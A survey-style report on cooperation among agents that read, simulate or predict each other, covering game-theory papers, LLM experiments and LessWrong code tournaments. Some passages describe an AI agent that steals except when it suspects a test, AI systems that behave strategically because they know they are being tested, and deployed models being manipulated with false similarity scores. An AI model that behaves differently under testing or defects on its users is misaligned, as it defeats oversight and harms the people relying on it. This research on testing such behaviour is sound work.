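4. The same argument with pirates 1 and 2 exchanged shows that pirate 1's program must reach depth d + 2 at least ¾ of the time. This contradicts the choice of d.

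Simulation without shared randomness can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, whereas CliqueBot-style programs can, because they compare program texts and don't have to detect a deviation in a random sample of behaviour. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can reach in this setting.

Taking several samples does help in some games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only when the simulation returns $4, player 2 averages $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with $2 by always returning $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 only about $1.69. Player 2 then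 does best by submitting a program that always returns $4. That program doesn't simulate anyone, so player 1 can run it any number of times.

### Paying to simulate

In practice, those extra simulations take time and money, which the model leaves out. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do.

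In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100k. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50k, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150k. Alice can also walk away, and then neither side gains anything. Without simulation, the system would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks away.

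Now suppose that Alice can pay $7k to have a programmer simulate the system and tell her exactly what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save the $7k by trusting Bobble blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect. In the equilibrium where Alice sometimes simulates, both players therefore randomise:

- Bobble defects 7% of the time. A simulation saves Alice $100k when Bobble would have defected, so it is worth 0.07 × $100k = $7k to her, exactly what it costs. She is then indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly.
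- Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. If Bobble defects, it gets $150k one time in six, or $25k on average. It also gets $25k by cooperating, so it is indifferent too.

Alice gains $16.25k on average and Bobble gains $25k, so both do better than if she walks away. The old equilibrium, in which she expects Bobble to defect and walks away without simulating, still exists.

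One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls, but she doesn't:

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15k | 5/6 of the time | 15% | $6.25k | $25k |
| $7k | 5/6 of the time | 7% | $16.25k | $25k |
| $1k | 5/6 of the time | 1% | $23.75k | $25k |

As long as simulating Bobble costs Alice less than $20k, changes in that cost don't affect her behaviour. Her behaviour has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she spends on simulation. Bobble's rate of defection changes instead. Above $20k, simulating costs Alice more than the deal is worth.

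Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players when trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. This means that both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. In such games, except for some with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

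The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition. In the model, a player who simulates plays its best response to what it learns, which is to defect whatever the counterpart does. An ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because its owner has already submitted a program that copies its counterpart, and the counterpart's owner knows that.

In other games, simulation can do harm:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the player who simulates. For example, if one player wins by guessing the other's number, simulation reveals the number.
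- It can hurt the player who simulates, even if it is free and voluntary. In one game, the only equilibrium gives that player 2 and the other player 1. If simulation is possible, the other player can choose an action to which the best response gives them 1 and 2 instead.
- It can hurt both. Two people could start a business and earn 100 each, but one of them will keep their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the partner can simulate that person's choice of password, the partner can steal the money. The person refuses to start the business, and both lose 100.

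### When a simulation reveals only the odds

Alice's programmer can predict exactly what Bobble's system will do, even if the system chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues instead let the simulator learn only the probability of each action. In their version of the trust game, cooperation earns each side $20k, a defection costs Alice $100k, and a simulation costs $2k.

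Suppose Alice pays for the simulation and learns that the system cooperates 99% of the time. She will still trust it, so its owner, Bob, has no reason to make it cooperate every time. He can lower the rate to just above 83.3%, the rate at which trusting the system earns Alice nothing on average. But then she can't recover the $2k the simulation costs, so she has no reason to simulate and walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible.

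Giving Alice a cautious option can solve this. Suppose she can also trust the system partially, which earns each side $10k if the system cooperates and costs her only $25k if it defects. Full trust is now her best choice only if the system cooperates at least about 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep cooperation at or above that rate. If simulation costs $2k, both profit in equilibrium.

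Learning only the probabilities of an agent's actions can be better than learning the exact action, because it protects secrets. For example, a simulation that shows only that someone picks their password at random doesn't reveal the password. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where cooperation depends on privacy, this weaker kind of simulation leaves players better off overall.

Later work treats simulation as a test that an agent must pass before anyone gives it real power. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) has an example in which an AI agent gets 1 for investing a user's money and 3 for stealing it. The user first simulates the agent once and rejects it, leaving it with 0, if it steals in the simulation. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must steal with the same probability q in both. Its average payoff is:

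> (1 − q)(1 + 2q)

This is highest at q = ¼, where the agent gets 9/8. If the user always ran two independent tests, the first factor would be squared, and the agent would do best by never stealing.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies cases in which the number of tests is random, up to some maximum. Repeated testing screens out bad agents, because if an agent misbehaves with a fixed probability, its chance of passing falls exponentially with the number of tests. It also disciplines them, because even an agent with bad goals has to behave well most of the time to pass. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that test designers should use this kind of analysis because AI systems may understand that they are being tested and respond strategically.

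### Recursive joint simulation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents have to be trustworthy, so one checking the other isn't enough. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates both agents playing each other and shows them the result before they act.

A single simulation doesn't help. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, any agent watching one knows that it is not simulated. Its choice can no longer influence its counterpart, so it defects.

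The device therefore has to give the simulated agents a device of their own. At each level, it runs a further simulation with probability p and otherwise has the agents act immediately. The innermost pair acts first, without seeing any earlier actions. The next pair sees what they did and acts, and so on outwards to the real pair, who see the whole history. Only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs.

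Suppose both agents use grim trigger, and one of them has seen only cooperation so far. It is real, rather than simulated, with probability 1 − p. If it and everyone else keep cooperating, the real payoff is 2. Defecting earns it 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect, and the real payoff is 0. Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − p) on average, which is no more than 2 if p is at least 1/3. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same threshold, since it must run a simulation at least a third of the time.

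Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability p of another round each time. Any pair of strategies gives the same average payoffs in both games once the repeated game's total is multiplied by 1 − p. Round k of the repeated game takes place with probability p^(k−1), so its payoff has weight p^(k−1)(1 − p) after scaling. This is also the probability that round k is the one round that counts in the simulation game. The result holds for any number of players, and it means that the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to the simulation game.

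The equivalence depends on several conditions:

- The device must simulate the agents faithfully, and they must see all the results from the simulations inside their own.
- The agents must not be able to tell a simulation from reality.
- They must care only about what happens in reality.

The probability of another simulation may vary with depth, as long as the chain is certain to end. But cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires that the maximum depth be uncertain or that there be no maximum. If the maximum were known, an agent that saw that many simulations would know that it was real, and would defect. The agents one level further in would expect this and defect too, and so on down to the innermost pair.

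As with other folk theorems, some of the possible outcomes are bad. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice, because each player must agree to use it and would refuse if it expected to lose. This requirement rules out outcomes worse than the default but still allows unfair ones, such as the split of 0.5 and 2.5 that Tennenholtz's theorem also allows.

Someone could already build a simple version of the device. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each give a large amount to a charity if the other did too. Each sends a program to Cecile, whom they both trust. Each program takes a list of earlier donations and outputs a new donation. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the outermost programs output. The programs receive only numbers, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they cannot distinguish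 the real run from the simulated ones. If the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to simulate the banks' systems convincingly.

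## What happens when an agent relies on a learned prediction?

An agent that lacks its counterpart's program, or can't understand it, can still make a learned prediction, a fallible estimate of what the counterpart will do. It can base the estimate on past behaviour, as a lender does with a credit history. If the counterpart reasons as the agent does, the agent can also treat its own choice as evidence of what the counterpart will choose. If the agent has the counterpart's code or parameters, it can use a model trained to forecast behaviour from them, without proving anything or running the program. A language model that reads its counterpart's code makes this kind of forecast.

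An agent that relies on learned predictions can act on conditions that proof and simulation can't check, such as "systems from this developer usually keep their agreements" or "this agent is about 80% similar to me". It can also predict people and companies, which have no source code. Prediction avoids the infinite regress too, because a trained predictor can answer without running the other agent. But the agent gives up FairBot's guarantee that it never cooperates with an agent that defects.

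### How accurate a prediction has to be

The calculations here and under the next heading are illustrations, not published results. Suppose one agent, the predictor, cooperates exactly when it predicts that its counterpart will cooperate. Its predictions are right with probability a, whichever action the counterpart takes. The counterpart gains 3 when the predictor cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate itself, so on average:

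- cooperating earns it 3a − 1
- defecting earns it 3(1 − a)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3a − 1 ≥ 3 − 3a, which means that a must be at least 2/3.

| Accuracy | Counterpart earns by cooperating | Counterpart earns by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

A prediction can therefore be quite inaccurate and still give the counterpart a reason to cooperate. Cooperating raises the chance that the predictor cooperates from 1 − a to a. It also lowers the counterpart's payoff by 1, while the predictor's cooperation adds 3, so the chance has to rise by at least 1/3 to make up for the loss. The incentive applies to whoever writes or trains the counterpart, because the predictor makes its forecast before the counterpart moves.

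### When both sides predict

Now let both agents follow the predictor's rule, each with accuracy a, and let x be the probability that each cooperates. An agent cooperates if its counterpart cooperates and it predicts this correctly, or if its counterpart defects and it predicts this wrongly:

> x = ax + (1 − a)(1 − x)

Unless the predictions are perfect, the only solution is x = ½. If two agents start out always cooperating and keep retraining on each other's latest behaviour, with a = 0.95, their cooperation falls to 95% after one round, 90.5% after two and about 67% after ten. Greater accuracy slows the decline, but cooperation still falls towards 50%. At that level the agents earn an average of 1 each instead of 2, although the incentive to cooperate is as strong as before.

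A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage. Suppose each agent also cooperates in 30% of the cases where it predicts defection. With a = 0.95, it predicts cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.9x, so:

> x = (0.05 + 0.9x) + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.9x)

The cooperation rate now settles at about 0.91, and each agent earns about 1.81. Cooperating is still the better choice because it raises the chance that the other agent cooperates from 0.335 to 0.965. That increase of 0.63 is well above the required 1/3. But DefectBot also benefits, earning about 1 on average against a forgiving predictor, compared with 0.15 against an unforgiving one.

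Two ε-grounded FairBots always end up cooperating with each other, because their random deviations are all towards cooperation. Two predictors would do the same if all their mistakes favoured the counterpart. Errors in both directions pull cooperation down to ½.

### Cooperating with similar policies

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that agents can cooperate when all they learn about each other is a single number measuring how different their policies are. Each agent submits a policy, and the policies then receive this number. In one version of the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each payoff is 1 higher than in the game used here, which doesn't affect anyone's incentives.

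In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. The player cooperates if the reported difference between the two policies is at or below its threshold, and otherwise defects. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the gap is ¼. The player with threshold ½ then cooperates only if its noise is at most ¼, which happens a quarter of the time. The player with threshold ¾ cooperates half the time.

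If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often:

1. The gap is now 0.1, so the other policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.9, or 90% of the time.
2. The player's own policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, or 80% of the time. The lower threshold counts twice, because it also widens the gap.
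3. The player saves 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because the other policy cooperates less. Its payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

Raising the threshold to 1.1 doesn't help either. The player's policy still always cooperates, but the wider gap makes the other player defect 10% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with this noise, two thresholds are in equilibrium in two cases. In the first, both are 0 or less, so both policies always defect. In the second, they are equal, greater than 0 and at most 1. For example, two players who both submit a threshold of ½ cooperate half the time, and neither can do better by changing only their own threshold. The result requires that cooperating give the counterpart at least twice what the cooperator gives up.

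The shape of the noise also matters. When the benefit of cooperation is exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, and the noise has a single peak, as in a bell curve, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak. With a symmetric bell curve, this means cooperation happens at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. If the designer of the signal can choose how to measure difference, the policies can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. The proof is close to Tennenholtz's. The signal is 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and a policy that receives a 1 punishes the other player.

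As with Tennenholtz's theorem, the outcomes can be unfair, but under more natural measures of difference, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff. This result covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, including the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The measure must treat the players alike and be lowest for identical policies, and large values must carry little information about the other policy. The proof relies on the fact that a player who earned less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This rules out splits such as 0.5 and 2.5, which Tennenholtz's programs can sustain.

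### Training neural networks to use similarity

A single threshold is easy to choose, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find the same kind of equilibrium. They built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function. A player's function raises the other player's payoff the closer it is to a fixed "cooperate" function, and raises the player's own payoff the closer it is to a fixed "defect" function. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Each network receives a noisy measure of the average distance between the two networks' outputs.

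The networks took turns training, each learning to maximize its payoff against the other's current version. From random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar policies raises a network's payoff only if the other network already does the same, so neither could gain by doing it first.

The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the reported difference was small and to defect when it was large. When these pretrained networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two networks' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from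 the theorem about equal payoffs.

The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The method teaches a network to distinguish copies from random networks, which is easier than distinguishing a cooperative network from a trained defector. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a network may therefore cooperate with counterparts that are too different from it.

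They gave the networks one number partly because networks can't easily read each other in full. At least one network would need an input as large as itself, but successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. The researchers knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks this way.

### Learning between transparent agents

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, avoided the size problem by using agents with only four adjustable probabilities:

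- the probability of basing its action on a prediction of its counterpart
- the probability of cooperating when it makes no prediction
- the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation
- the probability of cooperating after predicting defection

The ε-grounded FairBot is one such agent. Each agent can read the other's probabilities, and each must ignore the other at least one time in a thousand so that the chain of predictions ends. The agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma many times and adjust their probabilities after each game. Their payoffs are 10 times those used in this report, plus 10.

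In this setting, an agent can predict its counterpart's current behaviour exactly, but how the counterpart will change is uncertain. A naive learner adjusts its probabilities as if the counterpart will stay the same, and two naive learners end up always defecting. Hutter compared naive learners with agents that use LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a method that accounts for how an agent's own probabilities will affect its counterpart's next adjustment. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate almost all the time and earned about 1.9 each on the scale used here.

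Cooperation between naive learners declines after a few hundred adjustments, even if they start close to the ε-grounded FairBot. Against a counterpart that occasionally acts at random, always cooperating is slightly better than reciprocating, because it avoids rounds of retaliation. Naive learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which gives their counterparts less reason to cooperate. The same drift threatens the evolving population of FairBots that CooperateBots can enter. LOLA agents stayed cooperative for all 1,000 adjustments. They also learned to forgive predicted defections often enough to stop one defection from setting off others, but not often enough to make defecting worthwhile.

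Predicting how a counterpart will learn can also do harm. Hutter tested the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 30. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, each gets −30. An agent that assumed its counterpart would make very large adjustments got 0 against a more cautious forecaster, which got 40. When both agents used a simplified form of the calculation and assumed large adjustments, each went straight, expecting the other to swerve, and they crashed.

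### Inferring a counterpart from its moves

An agent usually can't read its counterpart's parameters, but in a repeated game it can learn from the counterpart's moves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round were chosen at random. Agents were not told which kind of counterpart they faced.

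The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They learned to defect if they trained only with other learners, or if the researchers told them at the start whom they faced. Weis and colleagues explain this by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that meets many fixed strategies learns to work out which one it faces and to switch to the best response during the match.
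2. Other agents can exploit this flexibility. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it, meaning that it made cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains for itself.
3. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

When agents know each other's identity, they don't need to learn from each other's moves, so neither can use its moves to influence the other. The extra information made the agents worse off. But this kind of cooperation needs many rounds, so the experiment is not evidence that prediction from past moves would sustain cooperation in a single game.

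In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested how well language models can model an opponent in repeated hide-and-seek. Each player chooses between two options, and the seeker tries to match the hider's choice while the hider tries to avoid a match. The opponents were algorithms, some of which updated their beliefs about what the language model would do next, so the researchers knew each opponent's exact beliefs and the probability of its next move.

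OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could use an opponent's belief to choose an action but had trouble estimating that belief. It picked the better action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it estimated the belief itself, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true belief. In a separate test, its estimates had about twice the average squared error of always guessing 50%.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar gap after training on opponents' probabilities. Its error more than quadrupled without the opponent's type and settings. Further training that omitted those details from half of the examples left that error about a third lower than the same amount of training that always included them. However, the predictions got worse for the simplest of the learning opponents.

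Xie and colleagues also found that an agent can play better without predicting better. Training Qwen on good moves raised its winnings against several opponents, but a model trained this way still made less accurate forecasts than a constant guess. In a game with two actions, every forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move, so an agent's success is weak evidence that it understands its counterpart.

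An agent can also fail to use an accurate prediction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. These internal estimates were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked. The models often failed to act on them, and choosing the best action given the internal estimate would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The estimates also gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and the models updated them less consistently over long matches.

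### Can language models predict themselves and each other?

An agent could try to predict a similar counterpart by asking what it would do in the same position, which requires some self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations, which tested for behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting how a model's behaviour would vary across situations, scoring each by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

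| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
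| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little special knowledge of themselves. A model's forecasts matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The most advanced models tested were not detectably better at predicting themselves. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. A counterpart's statement that it would cooperate is therefore doubtful evidence that it will, even if it isn't trying to deceive.

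Earlier evidence was more favourable. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and these models did better than other models trained on the same records. The researchers concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that differences between the two models' training could explain the advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

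*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a finding from the debate about introspection that is more useful for agents that model each other. A model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and its success at predicting itself may only be the extreme case. If so, similarity helps an agent predict its counterpart even without introspection.

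An agent may predict a counterpart better by watching it play a few other games than by asking it about itself. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. A model's behaviour in only five to ten scenarios accounted for about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones, and for 70% in the best case. The tasks differ too much from Blandfort and Pawar's to compare the figures directly, but both studies support relying on measured behaviour rather than self-description.

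### Telling a language model how similar its counterpart is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that their counterpart's decision-making was similar to their own by a given percentage, from 0% to 100%. The models then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each model made ten decisions at each similarity level.

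Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell as the score approached 100%, where it went back to defecting. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

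To explain the common pattern, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium. A player who considers switching to another action assumes that its counterpart will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stick to the original plan. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 0 with probability b and 3 otherwise. That is no better than the 2 it already has if:

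> 3(1 − b) ≤ 2, or b ≥ 1/3

This is the condition for a predictor's accuracy in another form, since a predictor that is right 2/3 of the time has a probability of cooperating that is 1/3 higher with a cooperator than with a defector. In Kundu and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by only 2, so b has to be at least ½. Most of the models needed a somewhat higher score to cooperate. The researchers retested five models with a larger benefit to the counterpart, which lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, and three of them cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference.

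The two conditions rest on different reasoning, although they look alike. A predictor responds to the program it examines, so changing the program changes the prediction. Two similar agents need not affect each other, and one agent's choice is only evidence of what the other will choose. Evidential decision theory counts such evidence as a reason to cooperate, and causal decision theory doesn't. GPT-5.4 mini tended to give the causal argument and defected even when the score was 100%. In the other models' written reasoning, arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, while concern for the counterpart's welfare stayed rare. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of how models decide and leave open whether ideal agents should reason this way.

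Models may reach the same conclusion without a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settle on cooperation when they plan optimally. In their account, an agent that predicts its own actions along with everyone else's can infer that its counterpart behaves as it does, and then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that the counterpart will cooperate too. Cuhel and colleagues add that shared identity doesn't matter, since their models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves.

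### Unfamiliar counterparts

A predictor's accuracy holds only for counterparts like those it learned from. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) gives an example with human predictors. The study had 72 students play a game in groups of three, in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who chose 0 against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability, but both models chose 50.

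The students who expected near-zero choices were badly wrong, but the mistake did them no harm, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Wrong predictions do more harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a predictor loses 1 if it wrongly expects cooperation and may lose a partner worth 2 if it wrongly expects defection.

### Imitating the signs of cooperation

A counterpart can also be deliberately unlike those the predictor has seen. Predictors rely on features that correlated with cooperation in the past, such as a friendly explanation or a high similarity score. If a defector can copy those features, the predictor's accuracy against it may be close to zero, even if it was high in testing.

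Suppose an agent cooperates with everyone who shows a certain feature. Some of them are reciprocators, which cooperate in return, and the rest are mimics, which defect. The agent earns 2 from each reciprocator and loses 1 to each mimic, so it does better than by always defecting as long as fewer than two-thirds of them are mimics. But each mimic earns 3 from the agent, compared with a reciprocator's 2, so designers have an incentive to build more mimics until the feature is worthless. FairBot doesn't face this problem, because no valid proof can show that a defector will cooperate.

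Language models seem vulnerable to such imitation. Kundu and colleagues told five models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted these scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Someone could manipulate deployed agents in the same way by giving them a false score.

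The models also rated similarity generously when they judged it themselves. On a test of difficult academic questions, their answers agreed so little that scores based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When each model read another's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity, the scores were much higher, and average payoffs rose from 1.02 to 1.62, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The overestimate raised payoffs because most of the models shared it. A counterpart that always defects, as GPT-5.4 mini did at every score in the first experiment, would benefit from it at the other model's expense. On most of the tests, the models gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, so a familiar style of explanation may be enough to make a counterpart seem similar.

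The theorems about similar policies avoid this problem by assuming that the reported difference is credible. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could report it, or that agents might see that they both came from the same code base. In either case, the reported difference has to depend on how the counterpart will act in the current game, and the counterpart must have no way to change it except by acting differently.

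## What happens when people and language models write programs that read each other?

Programmers have entered programs that read each other's code in several public tournaments, and in 2025 researchers had language models write them too. None of the programs described here searched for a proof. The human-written programs that tried to predict an opponent mostly ran its code or searched it for telltale words, while the language models read the code and made an informed guess.

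Three tournaments differed in what a program could learn about its opponent:

| | 2013 | 2014 | 240-character tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in the final results | 21 | 11 | 42 |
| Opponent's source code visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounds per match | 1 | 100 | 1 to 100, chosen at random |
| What the winner did | Chose at random | Simulated its opponent (two tied) | Simulated its opponent |

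### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen invited readers of the forum LessWrong to write a function in the programming language Scheme. Each function received its opponent's source code, had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect), and played one round against every other entry. If a function crashed or ran out of time, it got what it would have earned by cooperating, and its opponent got what it would have earned against a defector.

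Margaret Sy won the 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random; Sy's defected about 80% of the time and the other two about half the time (Mennen, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 2013). In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld remembers an early tournament won by a program that contained particular words but defected anyway. The 2013 and 2014 results show no such winner.

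Luck played a large part, since each pair met only once. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. In the discussion under Mennen's post, a reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. Here are some of the entries:

| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 runs | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
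| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Defected against everyone in the official run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected about 80% of the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Defected half the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Defected half the time |
| The three CooperateBots | 26 | 26.1 | Always cooperated |

Programs that nearly always defected took the lead from the random programs. Defecting scored well because so many entries failed to punish it. Another reader checked every program that had cooperated with selbram's program and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too.

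selbram hadn't set out to write a defector. Before the tournament, a participant had posted the program that Oesterheld later published as the ε-grounded FairBot, and selbram's entry was a mimicking program of this kind. It also checked whether the opponent could properly reproduce its own code, in order to weed out programs that didn't simulate anyone in earnest. selbram expected plenty of mimics to cooperate with, but none of the other entries got cooperation out of the program in the official run.

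Writing a working simulator was hard. The programs didn't receive their own source code, so they had to reproduce it by quining, and they needed their own timers in case a simulation ran too long. One elaborate entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code. Another entrant still submitted their program after noticing that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy.

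Quinn's program waited nine seconds to hurt opponents that simulated it. An opponent that ran the program twice would usually exceed the ten-second limit and score 0, instead of the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection. Quinn's program earned 1 point either way, so the wait would have no purpose in an ordinary game, but lowering a rival's score helps in a tournament.

The entries also bear on whether an agent should exploit CooperateBot. One entrant, whose program crashed, had first planned to defect against anything that cooperated with DefectBot, but dropped the test because other programs might punish it. Three of the entries turned out to be CooperateBots. Another entrant used a version of the test that ran each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, but had to cut parts of the program at the last minute and finished second to last.

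### Simulation without source code

The organiser of a 2014 tournament hid the source code and gave every program a built-in function for simulating its opponent. A program could set a time limit on the simulation and choose which history of moves the simulated opponent would see. The organiser limited the information so that entrants would have to make an educated guess from a few simulations. Hiding the source code ruled out CliqueBot, and with the built-in function, entrants no longer needed the quining and home-made timers used in 2013.

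Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. When players know which round is last, they have an incentive to defect in it, and therefore in every earlier round too.

Simulating later rounds offers a way out, because a program can punish a defection before it happens. One such strategy works like this:

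1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either, or the simulation takes too long, defect.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points and then loses at least 4 in the last two rounds. An opponent that plans to defect only in round 99 or 100 faces defection in all of the last three rounds. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in all 100 rounds, and two copies of the strategy do so. Their simulations of each other don't go on forever, because each one starts in a later round and the game ends after round 100.

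The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, and each run repeatedly eliminated the lower-scoring half of the field. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. In 963 of the runs, they and a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, reached the final together and cooperated throughout. All three simulated their opponent to see whether it would punish a defection. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting against DavidMonRoBot shortly before the end.

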